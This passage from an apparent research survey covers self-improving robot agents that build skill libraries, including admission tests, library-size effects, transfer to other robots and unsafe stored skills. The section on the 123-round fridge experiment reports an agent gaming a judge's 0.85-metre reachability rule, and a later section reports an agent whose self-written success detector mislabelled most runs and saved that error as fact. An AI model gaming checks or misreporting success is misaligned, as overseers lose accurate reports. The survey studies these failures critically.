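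Other systems in the survey add explicit rules against such a *regression*. Recursia limits how many previously successful starting states any one task may lose. It rejected a change that raised completed runs from 7 to 11 out of 50 because one task lost two such states and the limit was one. TinyAstral tests changes on about 1,150 pairs of tasks and seeds chosen in advance. A change must produce a statistically clear gain on the pairs it targets or affects, without a clear loss of two or more points on the rest. In ReSkill, candidates often improved on the eight layouts used in development but not on others. For tasks where this happened, ReSkill began to require a gain on a second set of layouts, whose records the coding agents could not see, and no loss on a third set.

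*Teach and Grow* (Nie and colleagues, 2026) combines test runs in new scenes with a checklist. Before storing a skill, the system checks where the skill should apply, whether it suits the software that will run it, how it detects success, how it recovers from failure and where it came from. For `place_on_shelf`, stating where the skill should apply would raise the question of height. A record of its origin would help an engineer identify the mug it was built for, but would not show whether it works on another mug.

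Rerunning every task after each change takes a long time. A hundred tasks with 25 runs each come to 2,500 runs, which at two minutes per run on a real arm would take more than 80 hours, not counting the time to reset the scene. If the skills are stored as code, the harness can narrow the list of tasks to rerun by finding every skill that calls the changed function. This is much harder with written advice, because a language model may apply it to any task.

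### Proving that a plan follows a rule

Test runs cover only the situations someone tried. Formal verification can cover every behaviour of a mathematical model of the robot's plan, including sequences that never occurred in a trial. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *VASO*, use it to improve skills for a wheeled robot and a drone. One of their rules is:

```
G(people_observed → X stop)
```

Here *G* means "at every step" and *X* means "at the next step", so whenever the robot observes a person, it must stop at the next step. Each skill contains rules like this one, along with a template for writing plans and a *labelling function* that translates the robot's readings and commands into terms such as `people_observed`.

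VASO first checks whether any behaviour could satisfy all of a skill's rules at once. Without feedback, 89% of the generated skills passed this check, and one round of corrections raised this to 97%. A language model then writes a plan using the skill, and software converts the plan into a list of states and possible transitions. A program called a *model checker* searches the list for a sequence that breaks a rule. If it finds one, VASO turns the violation into written feedback and a language model revises the skill. After revision, the plans satisfied about 97% of the rules. When Yang and colleagues tried four of the skills on new requests, the plans satisfied 92% to 100% of the rules and completed 80% to 96% of the tasks.

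The proof covers only the plan that the software checked, so each new plan that a language model writes from the same skill needs its own check. The proof also depends on the labelling function, which a language model writes and nobody verifies. If the robot's detector misses a person behind a chair, the robot can drive on even though its plan obeys the rule. VASO does not cover skills that run at the same time.

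A program can also follow the rules and still fail at its task. A model checker could prove that `place_on_shelf` never opens the gripper before the hand is over the shelf, but it could show that five centimetres is the wrong height only if the model included the mug's height. Li and colleagues consider formal checks easiest to apply to simple, stable limits, such as a maximum speed or a boundary the robot must not cross.

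## When does a larger library help the robot, and when does it hurt?

A skill that passed its admission test can still do harm later, because an agent reads it alongside other skills and on tasks nobody tested it on. Whether it helps also depends on how much the model could do without it. ASPIRE reports the most detailed measurements of these effects so far.

With Claude Opus 4.6 as its model, ASPIRE succeeded in 72% of trials on 60 LIBERO-Pro tasks, compared with 18% for CaP-Agent0 and 13% for π0.5. On the seven CaP-Bench tasks, it averaged 81%, compared with 68% for CaP-Agent0. These figures do not isolate the library's effect. When Lu and colleagues had the model write each LIBERO-Pro program in one attempt, it succeeded in 14% of trials. Debugging with execution traces and the skill library together raised this to 62%, and searching over several programs raised it to 72%. Debugging would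 help with the current task even if the agent saved none of its repairs in the library.

### Skills from 90 earlier tasks

To measure the library's effect separately from that of debugging, Lu and colleagues built libraries from 0, 25, 50 and 90 short simulated tasks. Opus 4.6 then wrote one program for each of 20 unseen long tasks and ran it on 50 seeds without debugging it. The 20 tasks comprised two versions of each of ten tasks, one with objects moved and one with a changed instruction.

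| Tasks behind the library | Objects moved | Instruction changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| 25 | 5.6% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
| 50 | 13.8% | 29.2% | 21.5% |
| 90 | 22.6% | 38.3% | 30.5% |

CaP-Agent0 had a 3.8% success rate on the same tasks, even though it could retry. The library did not replace practice on the task itself, since success rose to 43.2% with moved objects and 52.0% with changed instructions when agents could also debug each long task.

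The averages rise steadily, but individual tasks do not:

| Task | Version | 0 | 25 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the stove, place a moka pot | objects moved | 0% | 30% | 84% | 100% |
| Turn on the stove, place a moka pot | instruction changed | 0% | 2% | 68% | 26% |
| Soup and tomato sauce | instruction changed | 78% | 68% | 2% | 70% |
| Cream cheese and butter | objects moved | 0% | 0% | 6% | 94% |
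| Mug on two plates | instruction changed | 16% | 28% | 8% | 0% |
| Bowl in drawer | either | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the number of source tasks increased from 50 to 90, success rose on seven of the 20 long tasks, fell on eight and stayed at zero on five. The average still went up because the increases were much larger than the decreases.

The stove task's fall from 68% to 26% could be chance, because each percentage in this table describes a single program. Running that program on fifty seeds measures its success rate well but shows little about what the agent would have written on a second try. In another experiment, Opus 4.6 worked through the same ten tasks three times, each time starting with an empty library. Its program for opening a middle drawer succeeded 0%, 100% and 0% of the time, while the average over all ten tasks stayed between 59% and 67%. The rise in this table's average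 from 5% to 31% is therefore much harder to explain by chance. The stove task's fall could also come from a misleading skill added during the last 40 source tasks, since Lu and colleagues warn that some entries can mislead. Finding out whether the larger library hurt that task would require generating many programs for it with each library.

The same doubt applies to ASPIRE's reruns of early tasks with the complete library. In a run with Claude Opus 5 on the 20 long tasks, the coordinator chose five low-scoring tasks to rerun. Successes out of 50 rose from 0 to 26 for putting a bowl in a drawer, from 0 to 36 for a bottle in a drawer, from 37 to 47 for soup and sauce in a basket, and from 39 to 43 for a mug on a plate. A mug in a microwave stayed at 0. Overall success on the 20 tasks rose from 74.6% to 82.2%. But the agents had more time to debug, tasks picked for their low scores tend to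 score higher on a second attempt anyway, and nobody reran the five tasks with the old library.

### Savings on a real robot

In Lu and colleagues' test on a real two-armed robot, GPT-5.5 wrote the programs with and without three skills from simulation. The number of tokens, or small pieces of text and code, that the model read and wrote is a rough measure of how much work the debugging took:

| Task | Tokens without skill | Tokens with skill | Success without | Success with |
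|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 8.65 million | 5.11 million | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Lift a soda can | 61.94 million | 6.58 million | 13/20 | 19/20 |
| Open and push a drawer | 334.92 million | 81.67 million | 0/20 | 11/20 |

The token counts cover use up to the first success or, for the drawer task without a skill, until the budget ran out. The skills reduced token use on every task but improved success on only two. As in simulation, the 20 trials in each cell test the program from one debugging run. The researchers also chose the relevant skill for each task, so the experiment shows how many tokens a well-chosen skill can save. A robot with a large library would also have to find that skill among the others.

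The Rubik's Cube experiment measured learning on the real robot. GPT-6 Astra failed to solve the cube in the first episode, which lasted 51 minutes, but solved it in the next two, which took 39 and 77 minutes. The time per completed turn fell from about 17 minutes to 8 and then 3, and the estimated model cost per turn fell from $16.85 in the first episode to $2.89 in the third. But the episodes contained 3, 5 and 25 turns. The model has to inspect the faces and plan a solution however many turns follow, so the time and cost per turn would tend to fall in a longer solution even without learning. All three episodes also belonged to one session, in which the model could draw on its recent history as well as the stored skills.

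### What a library adds to a stronger model

Opus 4.6, the model used in the transfer experiment, is now well behind the best models. Lu and colleagues compared 12 models on ten LIBERO-Pro tasks in which objects had been moved. Each model started with an empty library and was allowed to debug. Opus 4.6 reached a success rate of 55.6%, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, reached 78.4%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 98.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 99.2%, so a library could hardly raise their success rates on these tasks.

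Three of the stronger models also attempted the same ten tasks in separate runs that carried skills from one task to the next:

| Model | Success, empty library | Success, skills carried over | Cost per task, empty library | Cost per task, skills carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6% | 97.0% | $59.72 | $35.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.4% | 97.0% | $35.37 | $13.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.2% | 97.0% | $18.29 | $13.30 |

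The gains for Opus 5 and Astra came entirely from one task, pushing a plate to a stove when other objects are in the way. Opus 5's score rose from 14% to 88% and Astra's from 54% to 98%. In a third set of runs, Opus 5 scored 0% on this task, so chance may again have played a large part. Cost fell more consistently across the three models, which fits the real-robot results. But Opus 4.6 cost more in its run with skills carried over, $35.00 per task compared with $23.58. Lu and colleagues did not design these runs to test the library, and the runs with skills carried over included reruns of tasks with weak results.

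*Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), which describes the system by Xie and colleagues mentioned earlier, compares agents with and without skills more directly. On ten simulated tasks, each from four new starting states, GPT-6 Astra eventually succeeded every time with or without skills, because it could reset the scene and try again. The skills raised its success rate on the first attempt from 72.5% to 97.5%, but average time barely changed, from 18.5 to 17.1 minutes. For a strong model, then, the main benefit of a library may be fewer failed attempts before it succeeds. This matters more on a real robot, where a failed attempt may break the mug, than in a simulator, where it takes a few minutes. The skills came from practice on the same ten tasks, so the result does not show how well they would transfer to others.

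Stronger models may also need different skills. In one of ASPIRE's tasks, a robot has to put an upright book under a shelf too low for the hand holding the book. Opus 4.6's program carried the book above the cabinet and stopped there. Opus 5.5's program knocked the book flat without grasping it and pushed it under the shelf, which worked in 68% of trials. A library built by Opus 4.6 could not have contained that method, and its advice on grasping might have led a stronger model away from trying it.

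In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same general skills, along with skills that experts had written for five simulated assembly and packing tasks. They then traced every line of each model's first program to its source to see how far the models departed from those skills. New code made up 24% of the lines for Opus 5 at a high reasoning setting, 18% for Opus 5.5 and 12% for Claude Fable 5.1. After two rounds of feedback, these models scored 74%, 77% and 64%. Four others, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote only 4% to 7% new code and finished between 44% and 48%. Chen and colleagues conclude that expert skills confine weaker models and give stronger ones something to build on. This is a correlation, however, and "weaker" refers to performance in this study, since Astra does very well in several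 others.

The most informative experiment would be to repeat ASPIRE's transfer test, which uses libraries built from 0 to 90 tasks and allows no debugging, with a model such as Opus 5.5. Nobody has done this yet. If that model solved most of the long tasks with an empty library, the rise from 5% to 31% would mainly reflect the limits of Opus 4.6. If it still failed most of them, the library could matter as much as before. The test may need harder tasks, because Opus 5.5 already reaches 97.9% on the long ones with debugging and skills from earlier tasks. Which model wrote the library may also matter, and the next section covers SEAR's experiments on this.

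Some existing scores also need clarification. The ASPIRE paper reports 100% for Opus 5.5 on two household tasks, but NVIDIA's project page lists the model as not evaluated on them.

### How skills do harm

A skill can hurt by ruling out a method that would have worked. In the *HexaShell* experiments, an agent with a skill for making toast carried each slice with one arm, and in three cluttered layouts it lost a slice this way. Without the skill, the agent succeeded by passing the slices from one arm to the other, which the skill advised against. Some skills also helped by ruling things out. In five other episodes that *HexaShell* describes, the agent without a skill used up its remaining steps on a repair that the skill advised against, such as turning a nut back and forth.

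An average gain can hide many tasks that the library made the robot fail. PRACTICE, a system by Bai and colleagues (2026), stores action sequences with their preconditions and recovery steps. Li and colleagues report that, across 300 simulated episodes, these skills let the agent succeed in 58 that it failed without them and made it fail in 32 that it could solve alone. The net gain of 26 episodes, or 8.7 percentage points, leaves out those 32 failures, which the robot's owner would notice first because the robot used to do those tasks. Some of the changes in either direction may be due to chance if the agent's behavior varies between runs.

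Compressing code into larger routines can cause a different kind of trouble. Woods and Seifi (2026), in *SkillComposer*, used a successor to DreamCoder's method to find sequences of calls that recur in accepted programs and turn them into single functions, which they call macros. One language model writes the programs and another checks them before they run. Adding macros changed the results as follows:

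| Kind of request | Success without macros | Success with macros | Calls without macros | Calls with macros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | 0.76 | 0.40 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Goal planning | 0.68 | 0.76 | 13.1 | 6.2 |
| Several steps of feeding a person | 0.98 | 1.00 | 10.4 | 5.5 |

Long programs became about half as long and succeeded just as often. Spatial reasoning requests, such as moving the rightmost banana to the left of a can, succeeded less often. Programs for these requests have only about three calls, so there is little to shorten, and a ready-made sequence may not fit the request. But each figure is an average of five runs, and the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 for spatial reasoning, so the drop could be due to chance.

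In other cases the skills are sound, but the agent gets the wrong ones. LYRA, for example, did much worse with randomly chosen skills in its prompt. A growing library creates a milder version of this problem because it holds more skills that resemble the request but don't help with it.

*From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) presents MEMO, which deals with this by rewriting the library. People correct the robot as it works, and the system stores each correction. Later it groups entries with similar embeddings. A language model condenses each group, removing repetition and contradictions and using code from successful subtasks to identify bad advice. The robot then has a few entries about opening things that do not conflict, instead of 50 that overlap. Without this step, performance levelled off as corrections accumulated. Li and colleagues report that performance on one task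 fell from 100% to 40% because the search returned irrelevant entries.

### The utility problem

Researchers met an older version of this problem when planners began to store what they had learned. Fikes and colleagues had already warned that Shakey's software would have to discard some of its plans. In *Quantitative Results Concerning the Utility of Explanation-Based Learning* (1988), Steven Minton studied a planner called PRODIGY, which derived rules from problems it had solved to guide later searches. At each decision the planner had to check which rules applied. With enough rules, checking could take longer than the searching it saved. This became known as the *utility problem*. Minton estimated the value of a rule as:

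```
utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies)
          − average cost of checking it
```

Suppose a rule saves ten seconds of search whenever it applies, and checking it takes 0.04 seconds. If it applies at one decision in 100, its utility is 10 × 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.06 seconds per decision, so it is worth keeping. If it applies at only one decision in 500, its utility is 10 × 0.002 − 0.04 = −0.02 seconds per decision, and the planner would be faster without it, even though the rule is still correct and still saves ten seconds when it applies. PRODIGY could therefore discard rules whose estimated utility was negative.

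The effort of checking the library matters much less when software retrieves skills for a language model. Comparing a request with thousands of stored embeddings takes a fraction of a second, and only the closest few entries go into the prompt. Rereading a 2,000-token skill in each of 500 model calls would use a million tokens, while the soda-can skill saved 55 million. Token use does grow with the library if the prompt lists every skill, as SkillComposer's does for its macros. Woods and Seifi expect the model to use skills less well as the library grows, and suggest retrieving only the relevant ones.

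However, retrieval adds a cost that Minton's formula leaves out. PRODIGY's rules came from proofs and had exact conditions, so a rule that did not apply wasted time but did not change the plan. A search by similarity has no exact condition. It can return a skill that does not apply, and the model may follow it. The balance in success rather than time is:

```
net gain = share of tasks rescued − share of tasks broken
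```

For PRACTICE this is 19.3% − 10.7%, or 8.7 percentage points after rounding. Minton's main lesson still holds, because a skill can be correct and yet not be worth keeping. But the harm is harder to measure now. A planner could time each rule check, whereas a robot has to attempt the same tasks with and without a skill to find out which ones the skill makes it fail. As models improve, there are fewer failures for a skill to fix and more successes that a bad skill could break.

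### Moving a skill to another robot

When a skill is moved to a new robot, often only part of it stops working. *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents RECENT, which rewrites only the parts of a skill that depend on the robot's body. A large language model first writes the skills as code, and software tests them on a common robot arm, the Franka Panda. Each skill comes with a description of the abilities it needs, what must be true before it starts and what should be true afterwards.

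The software then compares these needs with a profile of the new robot and identifies what does not fit. A small language model, which can run on the robot's own computer, sees the code before and after each such place and fills in only the gap. For the mug program, moving to a gripper that takes its width in millimetres might need three edits:

```
Old robot                        New robot
set_gripper(1.0)                 set_finger_width(80)
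set_gripper(0.0)                 set_finger_width(0)
if gripper_opening() < 0.05:     if finger_width() < 4:
```

The order of the steps and the decision to stop if the hand is empty stay the same. Some mismatches, such as an object that is heavier than expected, appear only once the robot is moving. To handle these, RECENT inserts checks into the program, and the small model can rewrite lines that have not yet run.

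Across several simulated robots, RECENT with a seven-billion-weight model had a success rate 58.8 percentage points higher than Code as Policies, which wrote its programs from scratch using a model of the same size. RECENT's success rate was within 6.6 points of Code as Policies with GPT-5.2-Codex, a far larger model. Li and colleagues report that success fell from 83.33% to 26.67% when the small model had to regenerate whole skills. This supports having a small model edit skills rather than rewrite them. A large model might rewrite whole skills without trouble, so editing could offer less advantage to a robot with a good connection to one.

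RECENT's approach assumes that the strategy suits the new robot's body. If the new robot has a suction cup instead of fingers, a small model could replace `set_gripper(0.0)` with a command that turns on the suction. The program would then press the cup against the mug's thin, curved handle, where it cannot form a seal. The robot would need to attach the cup to the side of the mug, which is a different strategy.

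*RESET* (2026) shows that how much of a skill library can be reused depends on the robot's body. Its agents moved eight tasks from one two-armed robot to three others and practised them again in simulation. In the final libraries, 94.5% of the skill functions for a pair of Franka arms were identical to another robot's. The agents reused 78.2% of the functions for the ARX LIFT2, but wrote 86.7% from scratch for the Unitree G1, a humanoid.

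Before practice, the original programs succeeded on no task on the LIFT2, although most of their functions ended up in its library. On the G1 they succeeded on only one task, 18% of the time. After practice, the LIFT2 averaged 80% success and the G1, a humanoid whose code was mostly new, averaged 77%. All the robots practised in the same tested scenes with the same success checks, and *RESET* attributes the transfer of tasks to these scenes and checks rather than to the code.

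## How can one tell that a self-improving robot is improving?

The number of skills a self-improving robot has accepted and its success rate in practice can both rise while the robot gets no better at its job. A skill can pass its admission test by fixing one recorded failure and still leave the task impossible. The success rate can rise just because the agent makes more attempts. If each independent attempt at a program has a 20% chance of working, an agent that makes three attempts and keeps the best one ends up with a working program 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the time, even if it learns nothing between attempts.

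### 123 rounds and no success

In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) describes a system that kept accepting skills for weeks without completing its main task. The robot was an arm on a wheeled base in RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator. It had to clear the top shelf of a fridge if necessary, then move mustard and mayonnaise there from the counter. The task takes about fifteen steps, and the bottles start out of view. Wang later added two simpler tasks, moving an object from the counter to a cabinet and moving one from the counter to the sink.

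Coding agents did all the robot programming, using GPT-5.6 Sol at first and GPT-6 Astra from round 76. One agent wrote the task programs, another repaired skills after failures, and a third found and installed outside models, such as grasp planners. People were allowed to repair the harness but not to write skills. A change entered the library only if it succeeded in a replay of the recorded failure and then passed paired trials against the old version, on new scenes and on a task excluded from practice.

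| After 123 rounds | |
|---|---|
| Attempts at a change | 847 |
| Accepted skill changes | 57 (51 of them to perception) |
| Human repairs to the harness | 113 |
| Successes on the fridge task | 0 of 486 |
| Successes on the cabinet task | 0 of 256 |
| Successes on the sink task | 14 of 230 |

Even the sink successes were mostly luck. In nine of the 14, a step had failed. Typically the gripper opened in the wrong place and the object happened to fall into the sink.

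The agents made one real discovery. At first the harness's judge reported the wrong reason why the robot couldn't find the bottles, so the agents tried to fix the wrong thing. A person then corrected the judge to report that no camera could see the target. After that, an agent requested a model for choosing viewpoints, found a bug in it and built a skill for looking around. By round 16, the robot was searching for objects it could not see.

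The agents could not write code that reliably identified "the top shelf". One of the robot's vision models could find shelves but not tell which was the top one, and another returned regions that covered several shelves. The agent could change only code, so it wrote geometric rules about edges and recesses. The resulting skill grew to 3,056 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds, and it relied on a second skill of 5,032 lines. In 27 attempts on two recorded failures, the rules fixed one failure every time and never fixed the other. Wang then showed four recorded camera views to a small vision-language model, which located the top shelf in all four. The agents eventually installed models of this kind, but the robot's programs never called them.

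The 113 repairs show how much of the improvement depended on people. For instance, the judge had counted a target as reachable if it lay within 0.85 metres of the arm's base. The agent learned to park the robot almost exactly at that limit, where the arm could not grasp the object. The harness also misfiled 88 proposals containing requests for new models, recording them as failed code changes. An agent that read this history stopped making such requests.

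This was one run by a single author, in one simulated kitchen layout, with no comparison system. The language models and the harness also changed during the run. The run can show how self-improvement stalls, but not how often it does or whether another agent would have succeeded.

### Why the changes did not add up

Wang explains the result with a simple model. Let *p₁* be the probability that the first step succeeds, *p₂* the probability that the second succeeds once the first has, and so on. The probability of completing all fifteen steps is their product:

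```
task success = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅
```

If each step of a 15-step task works 95% of the time, the robot completes the task about 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). Making the first step perfect raises this only to 49%. If a later step always fails, the robot never completes the task, however much the first step improves.

If a change improves one step and leaves the others alone, its effect on the whole task is:

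```
gain in task success = chance of reaching the step
                       × improvement in the step
                       × chance of finishing afterwards
```

Improving a late step may barely raise task success if most runs fail earlier. Suppose the robot reaches the grasp in 5% of runs and completes the task in 10% of the runs where the grasp succeeds. Raising the grasp's success rate from 20% to 80% then adds only 0.3 percentage points to task success (0.05 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.003). The improvement is also hard to detect because so few runs reach the grasp. Agents therefore see most of their failures at the start of a task and make most of their repairs there. In the later part of Wang's experiment, 57% of fridge runs failed at the first step and fewer than 3% completed the first four. A grasping change accepted in round 118 had performed better in comparisons on unseen scenes, but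 none of the next 60 runs completed a task.

The model leaves out lucky successes like those at the sink. It also shows why recovery matters, though Wang does not use it for that. If the robot could detect every failed step and repeat it once, with the same 95% chance of success, each step would succeed 99.75% of the time and the whole task 96% of the time.

According to Wang, an accepted change helps only if three conditions hold: the harness describes the failure correctly, the agent can make the necessary fix, and the test can show whether the fix helped. All three held for the search skill once a person had corrected the judge. For the top shelf, the agent had correctly identified the problem but could not change what the vision models recognised. For grasping, the harness often attributed the failure to the grasp when the arm had stopped short, and too few test runs reached the grasp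 to compare two versions.

The tests were also too weak for the number of accepted changes to measure improvement reliably. On new scenes, 22 of the 57 accepted changes tied every comparison. When the system reran 36 pairs of trials in which the old and new versions had given different results, 16 of the differences disappeared. Wang suggests starting simulated tests just before the step that changed, so that every run includes it, but has not yet tried this.

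### Learning or just more attempts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, tested whether agents learn from experience at all. Their benchmark has a control for each of five other reasons why a score might rise:

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| More attempts | Three short sessions with the same total time as one long one, and sessions without a library |
| Familiar tasks | Unseen starting states, and tests further from practice |
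| Information a real robot would lack | A separate judge whose data the agent cannot reach |
| Luck | Three repetitions of the whole run, including building the library |
| A larger budget | Equal development time |

In the short-session control, an agent makes three fresh attempts, each with a third of the time, and keeps the program that does best on validation runs. Comparing this with one long session measures the value of sustained work on a task. Comparing long sessions with and without a library measures the value of earlier tasks. On RoboLab, the hardest group of tasks, the results were:

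| Model | Best of three short sessions | One long session | One long session with its own library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 61.9% | 68.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 6.4% | 30.1% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.5% | 46.9% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21.1% | 18.3% | 20.3% |

Kimi did better with one long session and with its own skill library. It needed a median of 88 minutes to reach its first success, so most of its 40-minute sessions ended before it succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol usually succeeded within 21 minutes. It did slightly better with three fresh starts than with one long session, and worse with its own library than without it.

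GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to 60.6% when it used a library written by Opus 5, and reached 55.7% with Kimi's. Sol's own library consisted mostly of recipes for locating objects, with few checks on the grasp, and Sol kept reusing distances from earlier tasks after they had failed in a new scene. Kimi's library had more general routines for gripping. The researchers tested only one library from each model, so the results show that a library can help a different model, but not that Opus always writes better ones.

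Across all five groups of tasks, skill libraries helped most when a model already succeeded between 30% and 80% of the time, raising its success rate by 12 percentage points on average. They added about one point for models above 80%, because those models had little left to gain, and about three points for models below 30%, because those models rarely reused the skills they had saved.

Tests need to be repeated because chance successes can be mistaken for learning. On 276 combinations of model and task, two runs without a library both scored zero. A further run scored above zero 32.5% of the time with a library and 22.5% of the time without one, so only the ten-point difference is evidence for the library.

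The separate judge graded each finished program on starting states the agent had never seen, but agents could still read files that described the simulated objects. Opus 5 did so in 1,533 of 1,743 RoboLab runs. The rules allowed this, but a real robot has no such files, so these scores may overstate what the same agent could do in the real world.

### How far the improvement reaches

A new starting position is the smallest step away from practice. Wang and colleagues also tested Opus 5 at greater distances, both with programs and with VLAs that it had trained on the runs of its own programs:

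| Test | Programs | VLA |
|---|---|---|
| New starting states of practised tasks | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| Same tasks, with changed scenes or hardware faults | 59.7% | 55.3% |
| New tasks in the same simulator | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| New tasks in a different simulator | 28.7% | 10.2% |

Distance only partly explains the fall, because in the two tests with new tasks the agent also had to practise without instructions or a judge. It invented its own exercises and did not see the real instruction until it was about to write its final program.

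Results can also vary widely around an average. Programs practised on standard LIBERO tasks succeeded 66% of the time when the researchers introduced ten kinds of hardware fault. They averaged 90% under the seven faults that left the main camera alone, such as worn gripper pads or a shifted robot base, but 9% under the three that changed the camera's position, angle or field of view, as described in the first section. A robot's owner would learn little from the 66% without knowing whether the camera might be disturbed.

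### When the robot grades its own practice

One Opus 5 run shows how wrong an agent's own success rate can be. Without an outside judge, the agent wrote a detector to decide whether it had placed an object correctly. It tuned the detector on sixteen attempts, only three of which were failures, and in all three the object had not moved. The detector therefore had no examples of an object that moved but ended up in the wrong place. The detector later reported success on 699 runs and was wrong on 91% of them. The agent also used it to decide when to stop, so 637 runs ended without another attempt at the grasp. The agent then saved the detector's result in memory as a fact, and the error carried over into every later session. This run scored 4.6% on the real tasks, while two others with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

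Practice results can overstate how well a program works, even when a reliable judge scores them. On a real two-armed robot, agents practised each task for up to 12 hours and, on most tasks, stopped early after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs achieved such a streak. When an operator then arranged ten new scenes for each finished program, only one program succeeded in all ten, and two succeeded in only four. The agents had reset the scenes themselves during practice and rarely created difficult ones. In the task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, only 10 of Opus 5's 64 practice starts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10. Each agent practised each task only once on the real robot, so the scores are weak evidence of which model is best.

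### A robot that did improve

RPG shows the most impressive improvement. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 22 simulated tasks, where its success rate on held-out seeds rose from 28.6% after the first round of practice to 95.0% after the fifteenth. On the same tasks, ASPIRE reached 75.5% and CaP-Agent0 with GPT-6 Astra Pro 60.0%.

In each round of RPG, one agent attempts every task using only what the robot can observe. A second agent uses the same skills but also knows the exact state of the simulator. If both fail, the skills themselves may be at fault. If only the first fails, the problem is more likely to be its perception or how it uses the skills. A third agent compares the two attempts, along with any available videos of human demonstrations, and recommends a repair. RPG considers a change only if the average success rate across all 22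 tasks rises and no task loses more than one success in five. It then applies the same test to the combined changes.

This test counts only completed tasks, so a repair that doesn't lead to a completed task doesn't raise the score. RPG also had an easier start than the fridge robot, because its tasks already succeeded often enough to show how their later steps worked. Accurate diagnosis mattered too. After five rounds with the same budget per round, the full system reached 78.2%, while versions without the second or third agent reached about 51%.

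The library grew from 15 to 38 tools and skills, but it does not account for the whole rise. The largest jump, from 43.2% to 73.6%, came in a round that changed no skills. RPG had rewritten the agent's instructions to make it act on its current estimates instead of repeatedly asking for new observations. To isolate the library's effect, the researchers compared an earlier version with a later one on four tasks, holding everything else fixed. Successes rose from 26 to 37 out of 40. One repaired skill had been reporting that it lifted objects six centimetres when it had lifted them about five. It failed in 12 of 13 uses before the repair and worked in all 11 afterwards.

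The finished system also succeeded in all 30 trials on a real robot, while CaP-Agent0 with GPT-6 Astra Pro succeeded in 14. These results show how well the final system performs, but not how much practice improved its performance on the real robot, because nobody tested the first-round version there.

RPG lacks SEAR's control for extra attempts, which would have meant running several fresh starts with the same total budget as the fifteen rounds and keeping the best. The 220 held-out trials leave little doubt that the final system is better at these tasks than the first, but they don't show how much of the gain depended on building each round on the last, or how much a fresh search could have found with the same computing time. The curve also comes from a single run. Li and colleagues find that reports rarely state five quantities needed to distinguish progress from regression: variance, cost,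 the judge's error rate, whether the agent can see the judge, and how well simulated results predict real ones.

### Getting better at getting better

A robot could also improve the way it improves. For example, an agent might rewrite the admission test so that later rounds accept better skills. *Who Improves the Robot?* separates this from ordinary improvement with six levels:

| Level | What the system changes by itself | Where it shows a gain |
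|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing lasting, or only with human help | – |
| L1 | Its skills or models | The same task |
| L2 | Also its improvement procedure | The same task |
| L3 | Its skills or models | Across tasks |
| L4 | Also its improvement procedure | Across tasks |
| L5 | As L4 | Each new procedure also improves the robot more than the one before |

The survey counts a task as new only if it needs a different sequence of skills. RPG's held-out seeds therefore test the same tasks. ASPIRE's experiment with libraries of different sizes tests new ones, because it applied skills from short tasks to longer tasks. The 123-round system would not reach L1, because it never improved at its main task and people kept repairing its improvement procedure.

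L5 requires a direct comparison of the old and new improvement procedures. Researchers would give both the same starting library, records and budget, let each improve a robot, and score the two robots on other tasks with a judge that neither procedure can read or change. If the new procedure produces the better robot, the revision helped, and each later revision must pass the same test. A high final score is not enough, because a fixed procedure can also keep producing better robots.

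No system in the survey has passed this test. Luo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their review. They find evidence that robots improve, that some improvements help later learning, and that some systems improve their learning procedures. But no physical study has yet isolated a gain from recursion, in which an improved learning procedure helps to produce its own next improvement.

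## Can a stored skill make later behaviour unsafe?

Suppose a drinking glass 14 centimetres tall stands on the shelf when the robot puts the mug away. Line 10 of the mug program brings the hand to 15 centimetres above the board, which puts the base of the mug ten centimetres above it. The path planner avoids only obstacles in its map of the scene, and depth cameras often miss clear glass, so the mug knocks the glass over. The robot then sets the mug down in the right place. The judge compares the mug's position with the shelf's and reports a success, and the harness stores the function `place_on_shelf` with this movement in it. A week later, another program calls that function to put a jug on a shelf full of glasses, and the same movement could knock them over.

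Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, call this kind of failure *skill misevolution*: an agent stores an unsafe procedure as a skill, and the skill later causes harm on an innocent task. The argument that it could happen on a robot has four premises:

1. A harness keeps a skill because the task succeeded.
2. A run can succeed and still be unsafe.
3. The harness retrieves the skill for later tasks.
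4. Using the skill repeats the unsafe conduct.

Robot studies support each premise separately, some better than others. Only studies of software agents have tested the whole chain.

### What a success check leaves out

Most robot harnesses keep a skill because it completed the task or did so more often than the previous version. Li and colleagues designed RoboBridge's comparison of old and new skills to stop faulty experience from permanently contaminating the library, but the comparison measures how well each version performs the task. In RATs, Zhang and colleagues credit each successful run to every stored skill it used, and list skills with better records first. If `place_on_shelf` knocked over a second glass during another successful run, its record would still improve. VASO, however, checks plans against safety rules, and a person teaching LYRA could reject a run that broke a glass.

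The second premise has the best evidence. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety checks to two existing sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO and RoboCasa, without changing the tasks or their success tests. The checks cover eight kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as pressing on furniture with more than 200 newtons, moving an object that isn't part of the task by more than five millimetres, or tilting a held object by more than 15 degrees while carrying it. A check applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

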